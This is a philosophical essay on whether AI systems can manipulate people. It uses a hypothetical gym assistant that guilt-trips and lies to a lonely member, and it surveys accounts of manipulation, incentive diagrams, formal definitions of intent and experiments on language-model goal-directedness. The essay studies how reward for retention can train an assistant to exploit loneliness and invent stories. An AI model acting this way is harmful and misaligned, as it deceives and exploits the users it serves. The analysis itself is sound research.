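Dana's late-night message is the same whether the manager asked for it, the software company's rewards encouraged it, or nobody wanted it at all. Some philosophers would conclude that nothing in the sender's mind can be what makes the message manipulative. They define manipulation by the kind of effect it has on the target, so by their definition a program can manipulate someone even if it has no mind.

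### Defining manipulation by its effect

Anne Barnhill, in a 2014 definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically or probably not in that person's self-interest. These ideals are much the same as Noggle's standards for beliefs and emotions, but Barnhill sets no condition on what the influencer wants. Many other philosophers do, including Jason Hanna, who requires the influence to be intentional, and Moti Gorin, who requires a deliberate failure to track reasons.

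One of Barnhill's examples, which the philosopher Michael Klenk retells, suggests why a definition of manipulation might leave out the influencer's opinions. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terribly guilty and cancels. Mike sincerely believes that she ought to feel this guilty, so he isn't trying to give her an emotion he considers faulty, yet he seems manipulative. He still intends to keep her at home, so the example removes only one of the mental requirements that a definition might include.

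Allen Wood goes further and thinks there can be manipulation without a manipulator. In his view, manipulation gets around or subverts a person's rational decision-making. He wants words like "manipulation" and "coercion" to refer to objective facts about a situation, so that we can establish those facts before condemning them. If the relevant facts concern how someone came to make a choice, they can hold even though nobody arranged them. Wood also explores links between manipulation and Marxian ideology, which suggest a possible example. Workers might accept their own exploitation because of a climate of opinion that no particular person designed.

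Dana could then be a victim of manipulation without anyone or anything having manipulated her. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) also separates being manipulated from having a manipulator. He proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If Othello had come to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream, his jealousy would have been tragic but not manipulated. If Iago had turned out to be a cyborg, Othello would have had the same complaint. So Klenk thinks technology can leave people manipulated whether or not it has agency.

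Defenders of the instrument view could accept all of this, including that Dana is a victim, and still deny that the assistant is a manipulator, since people can also be victims of a climate of opinion. To call the assistant the manipulator, one needs a reason to treat it differently from that kind of background influence.

### The streak of mud

An influence-centred definition also risks covering far too much. Suppose a superstitious man who never steps on cracks mistakes a streak of mud on the pavement for a crack and steps into the road to avoid it. The mud has caused a false belief and an irrational fear, and has made him less safe. If manipulation is just influence of this kind, the mud manipulated him, which is absurd.

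Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives a sadder example. Daniel, three months sober, has recently left a destructive relationship in which he and his partner drank heavily. At dinner he notices a stranger who looks like his ex and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger hasn't manipulated him, even though seeing the stranger's face bypassed his reasoning. Cases like this help explain why few philosophers have tried to define manipulation without requiring intention.

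Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, whose post on the Cardiff University blog summarises their 2022 chapter *Manipulative machines*, think they can exclude such cases without bringing intention back. On their proposal, a feature or a piece of behaviour counts as manipulation only if it meets two conditions:

1. It tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making.
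2. That tendency is part of the explanation of why the feature or behaviour is there.

The mud fails the second condition. It is on the pavement because it fell off somebody's boot, and it would be there even if nobody had ever been superstitious about cracks. The stranger's face fails for the same reason, since nothing about Daniel explains why the stranger looks that way. Whether the shopkeeper's out-of-date sale sign meets the condition depends on whether we are explaining why it was put up or why it is still there. Somebody put it up because signs like that hurry people, but it is still up only because the shopkeeper made a mistake.

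Their main example is a hypothetical engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. It measures interest by how long people watch and how often they click. The engineer doesn't expect it, but after some training the algorithm shows users across the United States far-right videos urging insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some users keep watching because they like the videos, and others because they can't look away even though they find the videos repulsive.

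The first condition of the test is met for users whose fear or disgust keeps them scrolling, because the videos hold their attention without their deciding that this is a good way to spend the evening. The second condition depends on why the algorithm shows these videos and not cookery videos. It showed various videos and then more of whatever kept people watching, which these did partly by bypassing viewers' judgement. If they had stopped doing so, the algorithm would have switched to something else. The second condition is therefore also met, and the algorithm's behaviour is manipulative even though the engineer meant no harm.

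The first condition matters as much as the second. A weather service might also promote whatever brings people back, and find that accurate forecasts do. It would then show those forecasts because of their effect on users, but users would return because they have good reasons for wanting to know whether it will rain, so this would not count as manipulation.

### Applying the test to Dana

In version A, the message mentions the disappointed trainers because the manager expected this to influence Dana. If it makes Dana feel excessive guilt, the message meets both conditions. But the assistant would have made the same corrections in a letter to the electricity company, so Dana's reaction doesn't explain anything the assistant did.

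The test handles Version C best. Presumably the assistant produced many kinds of messages during training, including honest ones. If messages that played on loneliness kept more members, the rewards for retention would have strengthened the habit of writing them, and that habit later produced the message to Dana. She received it partly because such messages work on lonely people, and this can be true even if neither the manager nor the company wanted it.

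Version B is harder to judge than it looks because we know what the manager typed but not why the assistant responded as it did. The assistant may have predicted that the lie would keep Dana as a customer, in which case the effect explains the message through that prediction. Or it may have written what people in its training text tend to write when told to keep a customer no matter what. People write such things because they work, so the effect still helps explain the message, but much less directly.

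Pepp and colleagues require only that the tendency *partly* explain the behaviour, a condition that is easy to meet. A parrot that has learned "don't leave me" from a soap opera repeats words that a scriptwriter chose for their effect on viewers. If the parrot isn't manipulating anyone, then manipulation requires more than that the effect explain why the words exist. The effect should also explain why this particular speaker produces them. On that reading, version B counts as the assistant's manipulation only if something about the assistant, such as a prediction or a history of rewards, connects the lie to its effect on people like Dana.

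The variation with the careful developer is awkward for the instrument view. Under the explanatory test, the answer depends on where the lie came from. If the reward for retention taught the assistant that it could lie when a member was lonely, its behaviour was manipulative. If the lie was a fluke unrelated to retention, it was more like the mud.

It seems right for the answer to depend on that, and people can investigate it. The developer could retrain the assistant without the reward for retention and see whether the imaginary classmates disappear. Counting manipulative tactics, as researchers did in a study of goodbyes on six companion apps, shows how often a system uses them but not why.

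### Three ways to defend the verdict

*Manipulative machines* considers three positions on what we are doing when we call a machine manipulative. The conservative position is that algorithms manipulate people in the existing sense of the word, once we make a small change to influence-based theories such as Barnhill's. The dismissive position is that it doesn't much matter whether machines literally manipulate us, provided that talking as if they do helps us understand our interactions with them. The ameliorative position is that we should improve the concept so that it deals better with machines.

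Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour the third. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites their chapter for the idea that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, which sounds closer to the second.) In the Cardiff University post, they give practical reasons for developing a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intention. Algorithms that seem manipulative threaten people's autonomy and well-being, and we want to know who is responsible and how to prevent the harm. Once we identify the algorithm as the manipulator, we can stop asking what a particular engineer intended. They then argue that the company has a duty to take appropriate precautions before releasing a potential manipulator.

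An obvious objection is that this changes the subject, because redefining manipulation so that machines can do it doesn't show that they manipulate people in the sense that bothered us. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes the methodological dispute behind this objection. On a narrow standard, a good definition of manipulation covers all the cases and nothing else. A broader standard also considers the moral and practical consequences of using the definition. Klenk doesn't choose between them, and he regards it as unresolved how much weight the practical consequences should get.

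The complaint would be stronger if the existing concept clearly required intention, but people already apply it to small children and to Joan with her presents. Extending the word to a system whose behaviour exists because of how it affects people is a smaller change than extending it to mud. The dismissive position is less satisfactory, because loose talk can be inconsistent and a company that must take precautions against manipulation needs to know which systems the word covers.

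Recent philosophers disagree about whether the existing concept of manipulation requires intention. Renzo's 2025 account makes intention part of the definition. In a book published the same year, Shlomo Cohen treats the intention to operate someone like a mechanism as only one of several features that make an influence more or less clearly manipulative. The others include intruding on the target's thinking, exploiting her vulnerabilities, being hard to see through and having effects she doesn't want. Dana's message has most of these features even if the assistant intends nothing, so on Cohen's account it could be a fairly clear case of manipulation under the existing concept, though less clear than if a person had planned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2026 revision, predicts that many people will dislike both the view that manipulation requires no state of mind and the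 view that technology without intentions never manipulates.

### Klenk's indifference account

In the 2021 version of Klenk's own theory, someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. Klenk imagines the manipulator thinking, more or less, that he would have used the method even if it had shown her no reasons. The thought need not be conscious.

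Klenk thinks manipulators are indifferent to whether their targets see real reasons. He first called this carelessness, but changed the word because it made people picture lazy manipulators. Iago, for example, plans meticulously, but whether Othello sees real reasons matters to him only so far as it helps the plan. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, because a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he tells you is true.

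The 2021 definition still refers to aims, and a critic could deny that a machine has any. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaces aims with functions. A subscription page that makes cancelling hard has the function of keeping people subscribed, which explains its design whether or not any individual intended the result. On this reading, influence directed at a goal is manipulation when the purpose of revealing reasons to the target doesn't explain why those means are used.

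Klenk's example is YouTube's "watch next" feature. Its goal is to keep people engaged, and it is largely unconstrained in how it does so. It may offer a user an extremist video because similar people tend to keep watching. The selection doesn't depend on whether the video gives the user any reason to watch it. The feature therefore counts as manipulative, whatever its designers wanted.

Machines easily meet the condition of having no concern for reasons. A falling roof tile meets it too, and is excluded only because a manipulator must also have a goal. In 2021 Klenk suspected that machines might be unable to show such concern when they influence people. Most AI systems, he wrote, could not comprehend causality, let alone what it is for something to be a reason.

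If a system had to comprehend people's reasons to avoid manipulating them, the account would make almost every persuasive output of a machine manipulative, however helpful. The functional version avoids this result. Today's language models can list sensible reasons for and against keeping a gym membership, and the functional test is whether the developer trained and instructed the model so that giving people their reasons determines what it writes, regardless of how well the model comprehends them.

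Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of ordering a certain meal. On the indifference account, whether this is manipulation depends on what explains the remark. If the assistant uses shame because shame gets people to order salad, it is manipulating him. If it would have left the remark out unless the remark pointed him to a health reason he actually had, the assistant may only be rude.

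### Where the two tests disagree

Both tests count the hypothetical Instagram algorithm as manipulative but not the mud, since nothing put the mud there to influence anyone. They give different results when someone uses good arguments for the wrong reason. Klenk borrows a case from Gorin in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she has worked out that they will win the election. Klenk thinks there is a lingering sense that she is manipulating the voters, because she would switch to something else if it worked better. Under the explanatory test she isn't, because her arguments engage the voters' reasoning instead of bypassing it.

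The same disagreement can arise over Dana. Suppose the assistant from version C learns that one group of members is most likely to stay if it shows them an accurate record of how often they come and what they would lose by leaving. It sends Dana her record, and she thinks it over and stays. On Pepp and colleagues' account, the message isn't manipulative, because their first condition fails. On Klenk's account it is, because the assistant sent the record only to keep her, and would have sent the lie about the class if the figures had shown that the lie was more likely to work.

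The explanatory test seems to give a better account of what happened to Dana on this occasion, because she got true, relevant information and used it. Klenk's account better identifies what is wrong with the assistant, which would have lied to her if the figures had been different. Since the question is who did what to Dana, it seems odd to say that a system manipulates someone by telling her exactly what she needs to know. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the assistant on the market might reasonably care more about what it would do next month.

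The tests disagree in the opposite direction about frightening pictures on cigarette packets. Suppose officials choose a picture of a diseased lung both because it makes a real reason to quit vivid and because it frightens people. If the fright bypasses smokers' reasoning, the picture is manipulative under the explanatory test, because the fright is part of why the picture is there. On Klenk's account it probably isn't manipulative, because the officials wanted smokers to see a reason to quit and would have chosen another picture if this one hadn't shown them one.

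### Institutions and evolved signals

If intention doesn't matter, many other things may be manipulators. A hundred gyms might stumble on different cancellation procedures, and the gyms with the most exhausting ones might make more money and drive the rest out of business. The surviving procedures would exist because they wear people down, though perhaps no one chose them for that reason. This industry practice would be manipulative on both tests. Klenk welcomes such results and calls the phenomenon emergent manipulation. His example is the attention economy, which leads people to post a crasser picture than they otherwise would, without any bad intentions.

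This is tolerable. People do complain that markets and institutions manipulate them, and they aren't always speaking loosely when they say it.

Evolution is a harder case. Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female wasps, and males that try to mate with them carry off the pollen. The flowers look as they do because of their effect on the wasps. One can exclude this case by saying that wasps have no rational decision-making to bypass. But human adults do, and a baby's round face and large eyes work on them. If evolution favoured those features because they soften adults before they think, the baby's face meets both of Pepp and colleagues' conditions.

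One reply is to accept the conclusion but treat "manipulation" as a morally neutral word, as scientists already do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the evolutionary psychologist David Buss, for instance, uses it roughly as a synonym for "influence". Klenk replies similarly to critics who object that his account covers ordinary selling, since sellers rarely aim to reveal a buyer's reasons. He answers that influence can be manipulative without being wrong, so his account doesn't condemn all selling. This reply is consistent, but if manipulation is no worse in itself than having a baby's face, then showing that the assistant manipulated Dana gives us no reason yet to think anyone should object.

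Another reply uses Barnhill's condition about self-interest, which would exclude influences that are typically harmless to the target. This would exclude some signals, but perhaps not a baby's cry, which can deprive parents of sleep for a year. One could also restrict manipulation to behaviour, which would exclude a face but include a message. It would also include crying, however. Klenk's account handles crying better, because a cry often shows parents that the baby is hungry, which gives them a reason to act, and this is plausibly part of why babies cry.

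None of these replies is entirely satisfactory, and Klenk concedes a version of the problem for AI. He says a key challenge is to recognise manipulative behaviour without classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly. The problem is less serious for the ameliorative position, since someone improving the concept for use on machines may leave babies out. But each exception the position needs weakens its claim to describe what manipulation is.

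### Whether the explanation leads back to the designer

Someone who holds the instrument view can accept these points about explanation and still ask for a further explanation. The assistant in version C lied because lying earned rewards. Lying earned rewards because the software company decided to reward retention, and the company decided that because gyms would pay for it. If we trace the explanation back far enough, we reach people, and the manipulation seems to be theirs.

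In Pepp and colleagues' example, an imaginary engineer's decision explains why the algorithm is optimized for watching time, but not why it shows videos about insurrection rather than baking. To explain that, we have to mention how users reacted, which the engineer neither knew nor guessed. Even real designers with dubious motives may have little to do with a particular influence. Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, said that its creators knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology", but Klenk considers the connection between such an intention and the influence on any one user tenuous.

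If we attributed acts to their earlier causes, we could no longer attribute people's acts to them either. A girl whose parents always gave in when she sulked may grow up to sulk whenever she wants something from her husband. Her parents' choices explain the habit, but we don't conclude that her parents are the ones manipulating him.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which discusses chatbots under EU law, instead keeps both incentive and intention as requirements. It holds that we can impute both to an AI system from the intentions of its designer or user, the purpose of the product, or its foreseeable effects. This may be a useful rule for a court. But the paper also acknowledges that intention becomes more complicated when a system acts autonomously from its designer, as in version C. And if a foreseeable effect is enough to impute an intention, the word "intention" no longer refers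 to anyone's state of mind, and the account becomes very close to an influence-centred one.

The objection still exposes a gap in the explanatory test. In version A, the words about the trainers are in the message because of their effect on Dana, yet nobody would call the message a manipulator. A web page that makes cancelling difficult also meets the two conditions, and calling it a manipulator would be just as strange. The conditions identify manipulative things, but to identify a manipulator we also have to know what selected the thing for its effect.

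The product manager who looked at the cancellation figures and decided to keep the page did the selecting. The hypothetical Instagram algorithm did its own selecting by comparing videos and continuing to show the ones that held people's attention. Version C falls in between, because the company's training procedure selected the habit of playing on loneliness, but the assistant worked out that Dana was lonely, waited until late and made up the classmates. If nobody at the company knew what the assistant would say, the company has a much weaker claim to be the manipulator than the manager has in version A, even if one sees the assistant as an elaborate letter from the company. The assistant's claim is correspondingly stronger, at least in the undemanding sense in which a four-year-old can manipulate her grandmother.

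## The view that the system must aim at the influence

A middle position between the instrument view and the influence-centred accounts holds that something is a manipulator if its behaviour depends on the influence it has. A child who sulks to get a biscuit from her grandmother will usually give up if her grandmother never gives in, and Joan would probably stop sending her relatives extravagant presents if the presents never made anyone feel guilty. The shopkeeper's out-of-date sale sign would stay in the window even if it hurried nobody, so on this view it is not a manipulator.

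On this view, a system manipulates Dana only if it influences her in a manipulative way because of the effect it predicts. A system that acts because of a predicted effect has *functional intent*. Tests can show whether a system has it, and the term implies nothing about consciousness. This view requires less than the instrument view, because the system doesn't need an inner life like Joan's, but more than the explanatory condition, which even a rigid habit can meet if the habit exists because of how it affects people.

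### Having an incentive and acting on it

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four axes along which definitions of AI manipulation can differ:

- incentive: whether influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training
- intent: whether it makes sense to see the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective
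- covertness: how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them
- harm: whether the influence leaves people worse off

They think covertness is probably necessary, because they class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if she assents to it and as coercion if she doesn't. The father's open guilt trip doesn't fit easily into either category. Judging harm also requires something to compare the result with. The person's earlier state is a poor baseline, since people change anyway and often for the better. A better baseline might be how she would have changed without the system, but this is ambiguous, because without the assistant, Dana's gym might have sent no messages, or the manager might have phoned her himself.

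The middle position depends on separating incentive from intent. A system can have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it. It may have had too little data or training to discover that guilt-tripping works, or its training may have settled on a decent strategy that doesn't use guilt. A system can also manipulate without an incentive, at least in principle, since a system that produces random text could produce a perfect guilt trip by chance.

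Even an incentive combined with the right behaviour may not be enough to count as manipulation. During training, systems often try actions at random to see what happens. If the assistant tried a guilt trip in this way, the message might be covert, harmful and well rewarded, yet the assistant would have sent it more or less by accident. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts this as manipulation is too lax. They also insist that describing a system as having intent doesn't absolve its designers.

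*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system that earns reward whenever a user watches something. The user prefers either comedy or drama, the system knows which, and the user will watch anything that is addictive or matches the preference. The system can earn the maximum reward either by always showing what the user prefers or by always showing addictive videos, so we can't tell from the reward alone which strategy it will learn.

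Intent isn't sufficient for manipulation either. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of mathematics exercises so that students learn more. Such a system would be useless if it didn't aim to change what students believe. So someone who holds the middle position still needs an account of which influences are manipulative, such as the trickery or pressure account, because functional intent only connects the influence to the system.

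### Drawing the incentive

Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, a map of what a system chooses, what its choice affects and what its training rewards. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) divides the points on this map, called nodes, into three kinds. Decision nodes stand for the system's choices, utility nodes for what it is supposed to maximise, and structure nodes for other relevant facts. An arrow from one node to another means that the first causally influences the second, and an arrow into a decision node means that the system has the information from the first node when it chooses.

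For version C, the decision node is the assistant's message to Dana, and the utility node is the reward for keeping a member. The structure nodes are her loneliness, her past chats, her guilt about the class, her knowledge of what the membership offers, and whether she renews. An arrow runs from her loneliness to her chats, because it shows in what she writes, and another from the chats to the message, because the assistant reads them. Her loneliness also has an arrow to her guilt, which it makes worse. Two routes then lead from the message to the reward:

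- message → guilt → renewal → reward
- message → knowledge → renewal → reward

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* for cases like these. Suppose the assistant could choose how its message affects Dana's guilt, separately from the message's other effects. If that choice would affect the expected reward under every optimal strategy, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her guilt. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility.

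By this criterion, the training in version C allows an incentive to make Dana feel guilty and also one to inform her accurately. The diagram doesn't show which is stronger, because it contains no quantities. The training allows no incentive to change her loneliness, because in the diagram the assistant can read it but can't affect it. That might be different if the company rewarded a whole year of renewals, since a message sent tonight could make her lonelier next month. Carroll and colleagues point out that longer horizons give a system more opportunities to manipulate.

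Effects that don't add to the system's utility don't count. If the late message also makes Dana lose an hour's sleep, but tired members renew as often as rested ones, the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on her sleep. In version A, the natural utility node is correct spelling, and the path from the assistant's corrections to that node doesn't pass through Dana.

Designers can use the diagram to remove an incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) calls parts of the world "delicate" if a system should have no incentive to control them. A person's moods and beliefs are obvious candidates. For a recommender system, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones, with the predictions made by a separate model of what the user originally wanted. The gym could likewise reward the assistant according to how likely Dana was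 to renew given her wishes before the message. Making her feel guilty would then add nothing to the reward, provided that the separate model predicted her original wishes correctly.

But someone has to decide what the diagram's nodes are. Dana's guilt and her belief that the class misses her could be one node or two, and the assistant may not represent her either way. More importantly, the diagram describes what training rewards, so two assistants with the same diagram may message Dana for different reasons.

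### Intending an outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome. They assume the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, a number that represents how much it values the possible results.

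The paper defines an intended act separately from an intended effect. An agent intends an act if it had at least one alternative and expected none of the alternatives to be better. This is easy to satisfy, and by this definition the assistant clearly intended to send Dana something. To find out whether it intended to affect her guilt, we suppose that her guilt would be at the level the message would produce whatever the assistant sent, and ask whether some other message would then be at least as good. If so, the assistant intended to produce that guilt, because doing so was the original message's advantage.

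Applying the definition sometimes means holding several effects fixed at once. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and he wants both of them dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He would have no reason to plant it only if both deaths were already certain. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of effects that, if already certain, would remove the agent's reason to act. If Louis wanted only Rufus dead, Sibella's death would not be in that set.

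A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention accounts for this by also requiring that an intended outcome be the best of those the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues found a fault in this requirement. Suppose that users of the recommender system sometimes fall asleep with a video running, which earns the system even more reward. The system can't make anyone fall asleep, but because this is the best possible outcome for its reward, the definition implies that it intends only this kind of watching, and not the watching it actually causes.

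Ward and colleagues instead propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if her car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

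Lawyers don't always let people like Bob off so easily. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on criminal law, and says that an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. It foresees that its action can cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, either explicitly or implicitly.

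An implicit aim requires only that the agent had an alternative it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this test on the grounds that courts apply it in practice. If a man knowingly points a loaded gun at someone's head and fires, a court needs no further proof that he meant to kill. The test seems too broad for Dana's case. An honest note about how seldom she has been coming might make her feel slightly guilty, and the assistant could nearly always have sent a blander one. Carroll and colleagues, in their summary of the definition, replace the fourth condition with the requirement that the result benefits the system, which excludes some of these cases.

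Ashton also defines *oblique intent*, which covers side effects that the agent knows are practically certain if its plan succeeds. Someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance obliquely intends the passengers' deaths. Oblique intent toward the means would be enough for Baron's account, which requires only recklessness about them. The assistant would have to aim at keeping Dana, but it would only have to expect that she would feel guilty and go ahead anyway.

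### Changing what guilt can do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a practical test of aim. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do in each situation. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe won't adapt if someone widens the pipe. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit will change them if its customers become more sensitive to price, provided the firm finds out.

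These numbers for Dana's gym are invented. A plain reminder keeps 20% of the members who were about to leave, and a guilt message keeps 35%. The assistant gets one point for each member who stays and loses one point per hundred guilt messages because of the complaints they bring.

| Points per hundred messages | While guilt works | After guilt stops working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reminder | 20 | 20 |
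| Guilt message | 35 − 1 = 34 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

An assistant that is trying to earn points will send guilt messages as long as guilt works. The method of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can test whether it intends the guilt. Suppose that members would feel equally guilty after either message, and that guilt is the only reason the guilt message keeps more of them. The plain reminder would then also keep 35 members, but without the complaints, so it would score 35 instead of 34. The assistant would do better to send the reminder in that case, so it sends guilt messages in order to make members feel guilty.

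Unlike that calculation, the test for agents doesn't require us to know what the assistant wants. Suppose members have become used to guilt messages, which now retain no more members than plain reminders do, and the assistant learns this from recent records. If it switches to plain reminders, that is evidence that it was sending the guilt messages for their effect on renewal. If it switches to a made-up story about an expiring discount, the evidence is just as good, and we also learn that guilt was only one means among others.

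Without the small penalty for complaints, both messages would earn 20 points after the change. An assistant that cared only about renewals would then have no reason to prefer either, so we could learn nothing from its failure to switch. With the penalty, an assistant that wants points should switch when the guilt message's success rate falls below 21%. Engineers could give it records with different rates and see whether it switches at about that point, which would be much better evidence than a single change.

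If the assistant keeps sending guilt messages after the change, it may not have taken in the new records, it may be following a habit that doesn't depend on results, or it may be aiming at something other than renewal, such as getting a reply. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system seemed to be after the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that the system had not intended to get the coin.

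The habit is the hardest case for the middle position. Kenton and colleagues observe that a thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. They say many trained systems are similar, because the policy is frozen once training ends and only retraining would change it. In such cases, they therefore regard the training process as the agent, and generally not the trained policy.

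If the gym's assistant is like this, it fails the test, and the middle position implies that it did not manipulate Dana by itself. A defender of the explanatory condition will object that such a habit is enough for manipulation. One reply is that the habit may be enough to make Dana a victim of manipulation, but that this leaves open who or what manipulated her. If the assistant and its training process adapt only as a combined system, then the best candidate for the manipulator includes the training process, which the software company runs.

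But many current systems can respond to new information without retraining. If the assistant in version C stops using guilt as soon as it reads that guilt doesn't work, it passes the test on its own. The same goes for version B and for the variation with the careful developer. Under the middle position, all three cases get the same verdict if the assistant responds the same way, because the verdict doesn't depend on whether any person wanted the lie.

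### Applying the test to language models

The definitions that rely on expected utility are hard to apply to language models. Developers train these models to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, and neither step produces a readable list of what the model values. Ward and colleagues therefore also define intention in purely behavioural terms. If a system changes its behaviour when someone guarantees an outcome, that outcome was part of its reason for behaving as it did. They proved that this definition agrees with their original one if the system chooses the best policy under every change to its environment and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

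They tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model's first answer was meant to get the user to seek help. In another trial, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.

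These were demonstrations with a few exchanges, and one of them went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. If the test is applied mechanically, it implies that the model had intended to teach him. More likely, the word "C-4" led the model to recognize what it was translating or to give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, the gym's assistant might drop its guilt messages simply because a report about guilt prompted it to take into account that people disapprove of guilt trips. Engineers could check this by telling it that guilt now works better than ever. If it drops the messages then too, its first change is little evidence of its aim.

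Almost anything that adapts can also count as having intent under the behavioural definition. Ward and colleagues accept this, and say that attributing intent is more appropriate the better we can describe the system as a rational agent. Functional intent is then a matter of degree, and a system with only a little of it would be at most a borderline case of a manipulator. That seems tolerable, since we are also unsure when a growing child's crying becomes manipulative.

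Imitation raises a different problem. Carroll and colleagues think the simplest way for manipulation to arise in a model is for it to copy manipulative text, such as passages in novels. Perhaps the assistant only wrote what a pushy salesman in a story would have said next.

But a model can imitate a salesman in more than one way. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote the text, and that these inferences then shape what it writes, much as a person's intentions would. A salesman who notices that guilt isn't working will try something else. A model that imitates him well will also switch tactics, and so pass the test, while one that copies only his phrases will repeat them even when they fail. So learning by imitation doesn't settle whether a model has functional intent.

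If an actor played Iago to a stranger in the street and wrecked the stranger's marriage, adjusting the lies as he went along, we would say that the actor had manipulated him. Like the stranger, Dana doesn't know that she is dealing with a character. A critic could say that the aim still belongs to the imaginary salesman, as Iago's aims belong to Iago and not to the actor, but that comparison works only while everyone knows that it is a play.

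### Measuring goal-directedness

How strongly language models pursue goals is partly an empirical question. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This differs from success, because a weak system may be trying as hard as it can. They calculate it by comparing a model's score on a task with two others, the score of random choices and the score the model would get if it fully used its abilities:

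goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

A result of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, whose heights it could measure only roughly. In a made-up example, if random choice gave an average of 15 cm and full use of the model's abilities gave 17 cm, a model that managed 16 cm would score 0.5. The researchers estimated full ability by testing the model on each part of the task separately, such as measuring a block.

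Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models ranked in a fairly similar order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a reasonably stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

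The scores are a poor guide to what an assistant would do today, because much stronger models have since replaced these eight and the researchers left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. The study also covers only goals that the prompt sets, so it applies to version B but not to version C, in which any goal of keeping members comes from training. And a low score wouldn't clear an assistant of manipulation, since manipulation can be half-hearted.

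A later experiment is more like the test with the gym's guilt messages. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small mazes that it could see in full. In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the model needed a key to get through. It picked up the key in 100% of these runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in 17% of runs.

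The drop shows that the model collected the key mostly because of what the key would do. The remaining 17% looks more like a habit. In the mazes with no door, 75% of the moves that took the model off its best route were towards the key. In another set of mazes, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

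If the gym's assistant behaved like this, it would use guilt whenever guilt worked and occasionally when it didn't. We could then say that it generally uses guilt for its effect, but we couldn't be certain that it did so in the message Dana received. The same is true of any one compliment from a person who flatters customers partly for the commission and partly out of habit. Reaching a square in a maze is also a far simpler goal than changing someone's mind, so the result supports the method more than it supports any conclusion about Dana's case.

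### The reasons a model gives

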